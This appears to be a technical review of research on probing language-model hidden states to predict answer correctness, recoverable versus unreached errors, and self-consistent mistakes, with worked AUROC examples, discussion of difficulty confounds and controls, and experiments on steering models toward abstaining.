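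Part of the signal was present before the answer was complete. A probe for the same Llama model on MATH was trained on hidden states at the ends of paragraphs inside each chunk to predict whether the upcoming answer would be correct. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79 per cent. It was 14 points lower when 10 per cent of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower at 50 per cent and 5 points lower at 95 per cent. In a separate experiment, stopping each trace at the first answer that scored above 0.85 saved 24 per cent of the tokens and reduced the accuracy of the answers from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent.

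Some of the early signal may reflect how hard each problem is. The study has no baseline that sees only the question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, predicts that the reported gaps would shrink substantially with such a baseline and with comparisons between answers to the same problem.

### One label per question

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the same trace can contain both wrong and right answers. With recoverability labels, by contrast, all wrong traces on a question share one label.

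If the experimenter splits the traces at random, nearly every test trace will come from a question that also has traces in the training data. A probe could then learn, for example, that problems about circular tables are unreached, and score well on the test traces from those problems without finding any general sign of recoverability. All traces on a question must therefore go into the same part of the split. Kirin reports that this kind of leak inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

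The effective sample size is the number of questions, because all traces on a question share the same label. Suppose there are 100 questions, half of each kind, with ten wrong traces each. If the 1,000 traces were independent, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.03. The margin for 100 independent examples, about 0.10, is a better estimate here. Bulut and Kirin estimate the margin with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with replacement, and recomputing the AUROC each time. Each question should also have equal weight, or questions with many wrong traces will dominate the result.

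### The difficulty confound

Suppose an experimenter collects 500 errors from an easy set of questions and 500 from a hard set, with one error per question. In the easy set, 90 per cent of the errors are recoverable, compared with 20 per cent in the hard set.

| | Recoverable | Unreached |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 450 | 50 |
| Hard set | 100 | 400 |

Now give every error from the easy set a score of 1 and every error from the hard set a score of 0. There are 550 × 450 = 247,500 pairs of one recoverable and one unreached error. The score orders 450 × 400 = 180,000 pairs correctly and 100 × 50 = 5,000 wrongly. The other 62,500 pairs come from the same set and tie, so each counts as half:

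AUROC = (180,000 + 31,250) / 247,500 = 0.85

This score depends only on which set an error came from, so its AUROC within either set is 0.5. A linear probe could easily match it, because the two sets probably differ in topic, wording and length, all of which can affect the hidden state. Real progress within the sets would also raise the combined AUROC only slightly. If a probe kept the same order between the sets and reached an AUROC of 0.60 within them, the combined AUROC would rise only to 0.88.

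Bulut gives a general formula for correctness probes:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same question, "within" refers to those pairs, and "between" refers to pairs from different questions. A score based only on the question always has an AUROC of 0.5 within questions, but its AUROC between questions can be very high. In public data with 192,315 traces by DeepSeek-R1 on 91,573 problems, Bulut predicted whether each trace was correct from the success rate of the other traces on the same problem. For 92 per cent of the problems, there was only one other trace. The predictor still reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the trace or the question.

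Bulut then tested a real probe on 128 MATH problems, with 256 samples each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A probe on the hidden states of the first four generated tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong samples to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496, which is about chance. The probe had mostly recognised hard problems rather than attempts that would fail. Bulut says the result may differ at answer positions, and a small test in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggests that a probe there can separate right and wrong attempts at the same problem. On 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B answered both correctly and incorrectly, an end-of-trace probe gave the wrong traces an average error score of 0.48 and the right ones 0.28. With Qwen2.5-14B, the averages differed by only 0.05.

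Recoverable and unreached errors can't be compared within a question in this way, because all the wrong traces on a question have the same label. λ is therefore zero, and a predictor given each question's label would score perfectly without using the traces. The best available substitute is a second probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. That hidden state can reflect the question's difficulty but not what happened in the trace. If the final-answer probe does no better than this second probe on the same questions and splits, there is no evidence that the trace has added anything a linear probe can use.

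The end-of-prompt probe can be hard to outperform. Lugoloobi and colleagues used one to predict whether any of five programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would solve a coding problem, with an AUROC of 0.91. A probe that detects only difficulty can still help decide whether to resample, but then there is no reason to wait for the final answer to use it.

### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it can rule out |
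|---|---|---|
| Text features | Trains a predictor on the words of the question and trace | The probe relies on visible wording |
| Length | Predicts the label from the length of the trace | Unreached questions simply produce longer or shorter traces |
| Token probabilities | Predicts the label from the probabilities of the written tokens | The model's output already shows the difference |
| Difficulty matching | Compares errors on equally hard questions | The probe only recognises hard questions |
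| Shuffled labels | Reassigns labels at random and repeats the whole procedure | The score comes from overfitting or a leak between splits |
| Transfer | Tests the probe on another dataset | The probe relies on cues found only in one dataset |

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a misleading text cue. If a dataset mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can predict failure by detecting "2025" in the question. The paper therefore compares probes with a baseline trained on the question's year, domain, length and keywords, and treats a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it outperforms this baseline.

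Comparing a probe with a weak text baseline exaggerates the advantage of using hidden states. On Kirin's logic task, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. A fine-tuned language model that read the same text scored 0.770, though its score fell to 0.523 under a slightly different rule for labelling the answers. On Qwen3 reasoning traces, Subhnil and colleagues found that a simple rule based on trace length beat two of their probes in all 20 runs.

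Ideally, the experimenter measures how much the hidden states add to all the simple features combined. Kirin at first got this wrong by compressing 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of simple features, which left the simple features with almost no weight. The measured gain also depends on which simple features are included. On 599 new logic questions, adding hidden states from the final-answer line to a baseline of length and token probabilities raised AUROC by 0.095. When the baseline also included the prompt's length and the number of reasoning steps the proof required, the gain was 0.032, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.031 to 0.098.

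To match questions for difficulty, the experimenter has to use an outside measure, such as human ratings or other models' success rates, because the model's own success rate determines the label. The match is only approximate, since Lugoloobi and colleagues found that difficulty for humans differs from difficulty for models, and that the difference grows when a model reasons for longer.

When labels are shuffled, all traces of a question should receive the same random label. If some of those traces have leaked from training to test, the probe can then recognise the question and score above 0.5, which exposes the leak. Shuffling the label of each trace separately would hide it. Even a correct shuffle across all questions can't show whether the probe relies on difficulty, because it breaks the link between difficulty and the label. In the example with easy and hard sets, the experimenter could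 instead shuffle labels within each set. A probe that only recognises the set would still score about 0.85, so a probe trained on the real labels has to score higher than that to show that it detects anything more.

Probes trained on shuffled labels can also be too weak a baseline when some classes are more common than others. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) trained probes at the answer position to predict the true length of a list. On lists the models had miscounted, the probes were right 85 to 96 per cent of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7 per cent of the time, but always guessing the most common length would have been right 11 to 26 per cent.

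Successful transfer to another dataset rules out many dataset-specific cues as explanations for a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out difficulty. A probe that detects only difficulty will also transfer if hidden states reflect difficulty in a similar way across datasets.

### What can be known without internal access

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that a probe should be compared with everything that can be known without access to the hidden states, including the answer's text, the task's difficulty and the model's output probabilities. They tested this idea on a task where the model's response contains almost no text to analyse. A model read some premises and a candidate conclusion, then answered only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid, and the other half each differed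 from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning. The items came from 30 logical structures, each written in 20 topics, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training.

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. A linear probe nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Most of this information was already in the output. Villuri and colleagues define the margin as the number z that the model gives YES minus the one it gives NO. Without any training, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887. It was positive for every item, which is why the model always answered YES, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Replacing the cutoff of zero with a fitted value raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The probe's AUROC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 for this model and by only 0.008 for Qwen3-8B.

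The probes did worse when the models had to write the conclusions themselves. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, ten features of the visible answer, including its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden-state probes. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone. When Villuri and colleagues graded by keyword overlap instead, the grade depended partly on surface features of the answer. The probes picked up this artefact, and it persisted in transfer tests, so testing on new data doesn't correct a bad label. They conclude that open-ended writing can't establish hidden knowledge without controls for these problems, but they don't conclude that the hidden states contain no such knowledge.

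The evidence comes from synthetic tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters. In long mathematical traces, wrong answers may be as fluent as right ones, which could make simple text features much weaker predictors. The YES/NO results also leave open the possibility that the probe uses some information internal to the model. Qwen3-4B got 82 items wrong, and a probe trained on other logical structures gave the correct verdict on 63 per cent of them. The corresponding test for recoverability is whether a final-answer probe sorts wrong answers better than the trace's text, the token probabilities and the end-of-prompt hidden state combined.

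## Errors that vary and errors that repeat across samples

The labels "recoverable" and "unreached" depend only on how many samples are right. When a model is wrong, it may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one in every sample, and the labels don't record which. Early probe experiments on kinds of error sorted questions mainly by whether the wrong answers repeated or varied. A repeated wrong answer is easily mistaken for a sign that the model cannot produce the right one.

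### Sorting questions by their answers

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) studied Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and the instruction-following version of each. All four models predate those trained to write long reasoning traces. The ten datasets included trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions about film roles, arithmetic word problems (Math), and sentences in which the model has to work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to (WinoBias).

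They first trained logistic regression probes to predict whether an answer was correct. They used a language model to locate the answer inside each reply, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and applied the probe at the answer's last token. The probe's input was the output of a layer's last component, which worked about as well as the full hidden state in preliminary tests. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.76 at the end of the question. The lowest probability that the model gave to any token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.74. For the two base models, though, this probability did as well as the probe, with 0.85 against 0.84 for Mistral-7B and 0.82 for both methods with Llama 3 8B.

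To study types of error, Orgad and colleagues drew 30 samples per question at a temperature of 1. They chose 30 because the share of questions with at least one right answer levelled off at about that point. They sorted the questions by the pattern of answers and trained a separate probe for each type, using the model's greedy answer. The last column gives the range of AUROC across the four models on TriviaQA.

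| Type | Pattern in 30 samples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Declines in at least half | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | Right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | Same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer at least 5 times each, with counts at most 5 apart | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

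These types cover 96 per cent of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors on TriviaQA, and a question can belong to more than one of them. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and gave the correct answer, Blaenavon, once, so the question counts as consistently incorrect. When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, the model named the correct author, Frederick Forsyth, once and gave about 20 different wrong names across most of its other samples.

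The taxonomy also has subtypes that nearly match the distinction between recoverable and unreached errors. It divides both the consistently incorrect questions and the many-answers questions by whether the right answer ever appears. But the type probes don't use this division. The Welsh question has the same label as one for which the answer is Caerleon in all 30 samples, so even a perfect score on this task would not show whether the model could reach the right answer.

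### What the type probes separate

The scores in the table are also weaker evidence about errors than they seem, because each probe separates one type of question from all the others, including the consistently correct ones, where Mistral-7B-Instruct's greedy answer is nearly always right. Much of the many-answers probe's task is therefore to separate inconsistent, mostly wrong answers from consistent, right ones, which an ordinary correctness probe could also do.

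A single scale of confidence could produce the whole pattern of AUROCs. Suppose that 60 questions are consistently correct, 10 are consistently incorrect and 30 have many answers, and that a confidence score ranks the first group highest, the second in the middle and the third lowest. This score identifies the first and third groups perfectly. For the middle group, its best AUROC is 0.67, reached by treating low confidence as the sign of a consistent error, which orders 60 of every 90 pairs correctly. A weighted sum can single out one end of a scale but not its middle. The two types with the lowest AUROCs on TriviaQA are the ones that should lie in the middle of such a scale. Orgad and colleagues read these low AUROCs as meaningful because they are well above 0.5, but in this example a score that measures only confidence is also well above 0.5.

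The same problem is easier to see in WinoBias. Each sentence offers only two professions, so questions are either consistently correct or consistently incorrect, apart from a few with two competing answers. The probes for these two types had similar AUROCs in each model (0.83 and 0.83, 0.88 and 0.88, 0.84 and 0.79, 0.89 and 0.90). Both probes probably learned the same distinction between right and wrong answers, with the labels swapped.

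On the arithmetic problems, the probe for consistently incorrect questions scored between 0.69 and 0.91, much better than on TriviaQA. The highest score was for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which answered 89 per cent of the problems correctly. The test set had about 650 problems, so the model gave only about 70 wrong answers of all types. A comparison limited to wrong answers would be more informative for every dataset, but Orgad and colleagues don't report one.

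The type of error affects what to do next. Orgad and colleagues suggest three remedies for consistently incorrect questions: look the answer up, resample and use a correctness probe to choose an answer, or update the model's weights. Resampling can help with the Welsh question, but not if the model never produces the right answer. The type probe doesn't distinguish these two cases.

### Letting a probe choose among 30 answers

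Orgad and colleagues also tested how well a correctness probe chooses among sampled answers. They scored all 30 answers to each question with the probe and kept the highest-scoring one. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct got right with this method and with three simpler ones.

| Questions | Greedy | Random sample | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
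| All | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly correct | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Consistently incorrect, right answer appears | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Two competing answers | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| Many answers, right answer appears | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |

In the third row's questions, by definition, one wrong answer fills at least half of the samples, so a majority vote always fails. A random sample is right 15 per cent of the time, or four or five times in 30 on average. The probe picked the right answer on more than half of these questions, including the Welsh one, where one sample answered Blaenavon and the other 29 answered Caerleon. On arithmetic problems of this kind, the same model's probe was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random sample.

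All 30 candidates answer the same question, so recognising hard questions doesn't help the probe. That makes this result better evidence than an AUROC over many questions. Bulut's probe on the first few tokens of a trace failed this kind of comparison. At the answer token, however, the hidden states of Mistral-7B-Instruct carry information about which answer to a question is right.

The gain from using the probe depends on the model. With the base version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the probe chose the right answer on 62 per cent of all questions, slightly below greedy decoding (63) and a majority vote (65). On the consistently incorrect questions where at least one sample was right, it chose the right answer 27 per cent of the time, against 20 for a random choice. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell between the two Mistral models on such questions, with 43 per cent against 22. Even for Mistral-7B-Instruct,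 a majority vote was ten points better than the probe on questions that the model mostly answers correctly, so replacing every vote with a probe would lose some correct answers.

In the paper's text, Orgad and colleagues report a large gain on many-answers questions for which the right answer never appears. That must be a slip, because no method can choose an answer that isn't among the candidates, and the detailed results show zero there. They didn't test the harder task of reading the hidden state at one of the 29 "Caerleon" answers and predicting that the correct answer, "Blaenavon", will appear if sampling continues.

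### Probes trained on one skill

A probe for use on new questions also has to work outside its training data. Orgad and colleagues trained correctness probes on each of the ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, but their measure replaces any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value, so a probe that ranks wrong answers above right ones also scores above 0.5. Someone using such a probe on unlabelled questions couldn't tell that its scores needed reversing.

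When they subtracted the score of the best predictor based on the model's raw output scores, little of this transfer remained. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, the film questions and HotpotQA, which all test recall of facts, and among the datasets that test common-sense reasoning. A probe trained on TriviaQA also worked to some extent on arithmetic, but not the other way round, which the paper does not explain. It concludes that the models have several skill-specific signals of truth and no universal one.

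A probe that seems to detect recoverable errors on trivia may be useless on mathematics. Orgad and colleagues tested transfer only for correctness probes, so whether probes for error types transfer is an open question.

### Why repeated errors defeat agreement

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats across samples. Such errors are hard to detect with any of the four common types of error detector: those that use token probabilities, those that ask the model whether its answer is right, those that measure agreement across samples, and supervised probes on hidden states.

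For detectors based on agreement, simple arithmetic explains the trouble. These methods draw several samples and treat the share that agree as a sign of correctness. Suppose that an error counts as self-consistent only if all the samples agree. Every such error then has an agreement score of 1, the highest possible. A right answer can tie with it but never beat it. If u is the share of right answers on which the samples are also unanimous, then

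AUROC = u/2

With u = 0.7, the AUROC is 0.35. It can reach 0.5, the level of guessing, only if the model is unanimous on every question that it gets right. The detector measures agreement correctly, but agreement tends to be higher on these errors than on correct answers.

An average over all errors hides this. Suppose the same detector separates right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.95. If 30 per cent of the errors are self-consistent, its overall AUROC is 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.77, which looks respectable. If the share rises to 60 per cent, the overall AUROC drops to 0.59, although the detector performs the same as before on each kind of error. The share tends to rise as models grow, because larger models make fewer varying errors while their self-consistent errors stay about as frequent or become more frequent.

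Token probabilities have a similar weakness. A model that gives the same answer in 15 of 16 samples at a temperature of 1 must assign that answer a probability of roughly 0.94, whether or not it is right. Asking the model to check its answer is unlikely to help much either, since whatever makes it write Caerleon will probably also make it judge Caerleon correct. A supervised probe is less limited because it is trained with an answer key, and the choosing experiment shows that it can sometimes pick an answer that 29 samples contradict. But if most of the errors in its training data vary from sample to sample, the probe can do well in training by learning to detect signs of uncertainty, which self-consistent errors may rarely show.

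Repetition is common in mathematics and programming too. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, sampled repeatedly from Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. On MATH-500, 47 per cent of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, about 78 per cent of the failed programs produced the same faulty test output as an earlier failure. Independent samples are therefore much less varied than their number suggests, although programs with the same output may not be identical, since different bugs can have the same effect.

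One remedy for self-consistent errors is a probe that combines the first model's hidden states with those of a second model acting as a verifier, since different models often repeat different wrong answers. Simhi and colleagues found a related difference in questions that two models both knew but that at least one got wrong under an altered prompt. Only between 10 and 36 per cent of these questions caused errors in both models. A second model can therefore help to show that Caerleon is wrong, but it is much less useful for telling whether the first model would ever have answered Blaenavon, because that depends on the first model's own probabilities.

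### Repeated answers and reachable ones

Agreement describes the wrong answers and recoverability depends on the right ones, so the two distinctions give four cases. In the top left case, 16 more samples at the same success rate would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one right answer.

| | Recoverable | Unreached |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated** (one wrong answer fills at least half of the samples) | 14 samples give the same wrong answer and 2 give the right one | All 16 samples give the same wrong answer |
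| **Varying** (no wrong answer fills half of the samples) | 5 samples are right and the other 11 give different wrong answers | All 16 samples give different wrong answers |

The two distinctions are not independent. If one wrong answer takes up a share w of the samples, the right answer can have at most 1 − w, so a heavily repeated error always leaves a low success rate, though a low rate can still be enough. Scattered answers don't imply a high success rate, because the model may be close to the right answer or guessing blindly. The two cases in the top row look almost alike on agreement alone, with scores of 14/16 and 16/16.

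The subtypes of Orgad and colleagues correspond roughly to all four cells, although their many-answers type requires more than ten different answers, and one of those can still fill half of the samples. Their type probes distinguish only the rows, with one class for each. The questions with two competing answers are all recoverable, and many have a wrong answer that fills close to half of the samples, so they fall in both rows of the left column. The self-consistent errors cover the top row if a clear majority of samples has to match, but only the top right cell if every sample does. Even then, that cell may contain questions that the model could answer with more attempts.

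A question's column can depend on which samples were drawn. If the model's true success rate on the Welsh question is 1 in 30, a fresh set of 30 samples would contain no right answer 36 per cent of the time, and the question would move from the top left cell to the top right. The choosing probe looks most impressive on questions with only one success, but these questions also have the least reliable labels.

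How a question is classified can also depend on the sampling procedure. Chen and colleagues compared independent sampling with a method that shows the model its previous attempt and whether it was correct, along with details of failed tests for programs. Adding this feedback, rather than showing the previous answer alone, cut the rate at which the model repeated a wrong answer from 62.8 to 35.9 per cent, averaged over two models and three benchmarks. Their full method also starts afresh every five attempts. Within 24 graded attempts per problem, it raised the share of problems solved from 77.4 to 80.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 78.2 to 84.5 per cent for Olmo-3. Models can therefore solve some problems that seem beyond them under independent sampling if they are given feedback on their wrong answers. The method needs an answer key or a set of tests, so it can't replace a probe where neither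 exists.

### Errors made despite knowledge

Simhi and colleagues distinguish between errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge, a distinction that fits the table's columns better than its rows. They ran Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

To build the labels, they showed the model three solved examples followed by the question. They took one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5, each limited to five tokens, and searched for an exact match with the answer key. They attributed the error to ignorance if all six attempts failed, and treated the fact as known if all six succeeded. They dropped the questions in between, which made up about 5 per cent. That share is small partly because a temperature of 0.5 makes samples similar.

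They then asked the known questions again under four altered prompts. One only told the model to be accurate. Another put the request in the voice of a persona, such as a nervous grandmother. A third told a story, with typing errors, about a weak student sitting a hard test. The fourth put three false answers before the question, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. They counted a wrong greedy answer to any of these prompts as an error despite knowledge. For example, Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under the neutral prompt but chose the Pacific when told to be accurate. The models answered between 4 and 24 per cent of the known questions wrongly, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, and did so most often after the false answers.

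An error despite knowledge is recoverable in a looser sense than the one in the table. The model answers correctly under the neutral prompt, but it answered each altered prompt only once. More samples under the altered prompt might therefore all be wrong, and they may or may not repeat the same error. The ignorance class corresponds to the unreached column, but it doesn't separate repeated errors from varying ones. It also rests on only six attempts, and even if these were independent samples, six failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 39 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

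Simhi and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on these settings. Across eight combinations of examples, temperature, answer length and number of samples, the labels on 1,000 TriviaQA questions agreed 92 to 94 per cent of the time on average. Agreement fell to about 80 per cent when they removed the solved examples. *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?* (2025) reports much less stability among methods for finding gaps in a model's knowledge. Shuffling the answer options could reduce a method's agreement with itself to around 40 per cent, and two methods given the same model, data and prompt could agree in as few as 7 per cent of cases. The 40 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to open questions, which have no options to shuffle, but whether a model is labelled as not knowing an answer still depends on the procedure as well as the model.

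The probe was a linear support vector machine, which also takes a weighted sum of the hidden state but chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between classes. It used the hidden state at the last answer token. The researchers used up to 1,000 examples of each class, 70 per cent for training and the rest for testing. The probe first sorted answers into three classes: correct, wrong despite knowledge and wrong from ignorance. Its accuracy was 60 to 70 per cent after the false answers and about 50 per cent with the other prompts, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In a second test, the researchers left out the correct answers, and the probe only had to separate the two kinds of error. Its accuracy came close to 80 per cent in some cases after the false answers and stayed above the chance level of 50 per cent with the milder prompts.

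Unlike the type probes of Orgad and colleagues, that second test compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers. The higher accuracy calls for caution because it comes from the prompt with false answers, where the model may be continuing a pattern of false statements. Under that prompt, Llama-3.1 named John F. Kennedy as the first chancellor of united Germany. A hidden state that reflects such imitation would be easy to classify, but imitation has little in common with an ordinary sampling error.

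The second reason is that the two classes come from opposite extremes of difficulty, so a probe could separate them by detecting whether the subject is familiar or obscure. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe at the end of the question that could predict errors before the model made them, but they used it to separate errors made despite knowledge from correct answers, and the model knows the answer to every question in that comparison.

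## Predicting reachable answers before the model answers

By the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the whole question but generated nothing. A probe on the hidden state at that token could help decide whether an answer is worth generating. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether such a probe can predict if the model can reach a correct answer.

### Six answers to each of 4,000 questions

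The experiment used 4,000 PopQA questions about directors, authors, parents, capital cities and similar facts, with 1,000 from each of four levels of popularity of the question's subject. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The prompt allowed them to answer "I don't know" and included an example of this answer to a question about the father of an invented person. For each question, each model gave one greedy answer and five sampled answers at temperature 0.7. The table shows the number of questions in each of the four main classes.

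| Class | Greedy answer | Five samples | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Any result | 845 | 472 | 644 |
| Recoverable error | Wrong | At least one right | 71 | 33 | 35 |
| Uncertain error | Wrong | None right, at most two repeat the greedy answer | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Confident error | Wrong | None right, at least four repeat the greedy answer | 259 | 83 | 576 |

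Most of the remaining questions are abstentions, since the models declined to answer between 57 and 78 per cent of the 4,000.

The probe's label records only whether any of the six answers is right, so its training data include correct answers and abstentions as well as errors. Its weights come from a formula:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)^(−1) Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much the entries of the hidden state vary, separately and together, among questions of the same class. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that limits the correction for this variation. Suppose a hidden state has two unrelated entries, the class averages differ by 2 in the first and 1 in the second, and the within-class variances are 16 and 1. With λ close to zero, the weights are proportional to 2/16 = 0.125 and 1/1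 = 1. The probe relies mostly on the second entry because, although the class averages differ less there, the values vary much less within each class.

Sadeghi and Becker read the hidden state a little before the middle layer. They split the questions into two halves and scored each half with a probe fitted to the other.

### The probe against first-token entropy

The baseline is the entropy of the answer's first token, which needs no hidden states:

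H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the first token is v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy is zero when one token has probability 1.

Across all questions, the probe predicted whether any of the six answers was right with an AUROC of 0.915 for Llama, 0.945 for Qwen and 0.933 for Gemma. Its AUROC was higher than the entropy's by 0.15 for Llama and 0.11 for Gemma. For Qwen, the paper's comparison with entropy gives the probe an AUROC of 0.877, about the same as the entropy's 0.879. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from 0.945.

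These scores are a poor measure of how well the probe predicts wrong answers, because abstentions make up most of the class with no right answer (82 per cent for Llama, 92 per cent for Qwen and 68 per cent for Gemma). The probe therefore learns mainly to separate questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. Llama's overall AUROC of about 0.92 could combine an AUROC of 0.97 against the abstentions with one of only 0.67 against the wrong answers (0.82 × 0.97 + 0.18 × 0.67 ≈ 0.92).

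Among wrong answers, the probe separated recoverable from unreached errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.64. It beat entropy by 0.13 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemma, but did not clearly beat it for Qwen. Entropy was close to chance for Llama and Gemma, probably because unreached errors include both confident ones with low entropy and uncertain ones with high entropy, while recoverable errors fall in between.

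The drop from above 0.9 to little more than 0.6 is partly expected. When a model usually answers a question correctly, its greedy answer is mostly right too, so limiting the comparison to errors removes most of these questions. The probe then has to separate low success rates from even lower ones. With so few samples, sampling also often misses correct answers the model could reach, so some recoverable errors are labelled unrecoverable. The recoverable classes are also tiny. Gemma has only 35 recoverable errors, and by a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.62 based on that many has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.10. Sadeghi and Becker found that the gain over entropy was statistically distinguishable from zero for Llama and Gemma, but its size is very uncertain.

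With the abstentions added back, the probe beat entropy in all three models, by 0.09 to 0.37, at predicting whether any sample is right when the greedy answer is wrong or an abstention. Entropy is a poor guide here because it is low both when a model is almost certain to write "I don't know" and when it is almost certain to state a particular fact.

The probe did not separate uncertain from confident errors better than the entropy in any model. Its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.71, against 0.69 to 0.87 for the entropy, and the difference was statistically clear for Llama and Gemma. This is unsurprising because the two classes differ by how often the model repeats the same answer, which the entropy measures almost directly, whereas the probe was trained only on whether a right answer appeared. A probe trained on uncertain against confident errors might do better, but the experiment doesn't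 include one, or one trained on wrong answers alone.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also used the hidden state to steer the models, which means changing what they do by adding a vector to the hidden states during answer generation. The vector, Δμ, pointed from questions with a right answer among the six towards questions without one.

Δμ differs from the probe's weights. In the two-entry example, Δμ is (2, 1), so steering pushes mainly along the first entry, which the probe almost ignores. The paper's main experiments, on truthfulness and sentiment, show that the direction that best detects a concept generally isn't the one that best changes the model's behaviour. The two directions differ less in their effects for "unknown", where steering along the probe's direction raised abstention on uncertain errors 73 to 100 per cent as much as steering along Δμ did.

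To compare directions fairly, the researchers set the steering strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount. Steering along Δμ turned an additional 44 per cent of Llama's uncertain errors into abstentions, 30 per cent of Qwen's and 18 per cent of Gemma's. It converted only 2 to 5 per cent of confident errors, and 1 to 7 per cent of the correct answers were lost. A random direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by at most 9 percentage points.

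Pushing harder along this direction doesn't solve the problem of confident errors, where the model repeats a wrong answer. At four times the usual strength, Llama abstained 40 points more often on these errors but also 33 points more often on correct answers, so the direction hardly distinguishes the two.

Steering corrected only 11 per cent of recoverable errors for Llama and 3 per cent each for Qwen and Gemma. Steering in a random direction corrected 6 per cent each for Llama and Qwen and 9 per cent for Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that these corrections came from small pushes on nearly tied answers, and that steering did not retrieve the fact.

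The probe is more useful for choosing which questions to steer. The researchers required in advance that such a filter keep at least 80 per cent of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers. A filter based on the probe met this requirement only for Qwen, and one based on first-token entropy met it only for Llama. In all three models, the probe filter produced more abstentions on uncertain errors than steering every question more weakly, with the same number of correct answers lost. The difference was large only for Qwen, at 25 points compared with 12.

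### Earlier predictors of success and of spread

Training a predictor on success rates goes back at least to 2022. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, drew 30 samples per trivia question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". For a predicted probability s, the average loss on this question is

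−[(2/3) log(s) + (1/3) log(1 − s)]

which is smallest at s = 2/3. The predictor therefore learns to estimate the success rate itself.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor by adding an extra output to the model and retraining all of the model's weights, so the hidden states changed during training, unlike with a linear probe. Their largest predictor, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions. This AUROC measures how well the predictor separates questions the model answers correctly more than half the time from all the others, so a question can count as unknown even if the model sometimes answers it correctly. On GSM8K, the predictor's AUROC was 0.624 after training on trivia alone and 0.752 after training on trivia, story completion, arithmetic and programming.

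The estimate also depended on the information in the prompt. The model's estimated chance of correctly naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013 rose from 18 to 78 per cent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

The method is still in use. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates success rates from 20 samples per question and uses them to check that another internal signal adds information beyond knowledge of the question.

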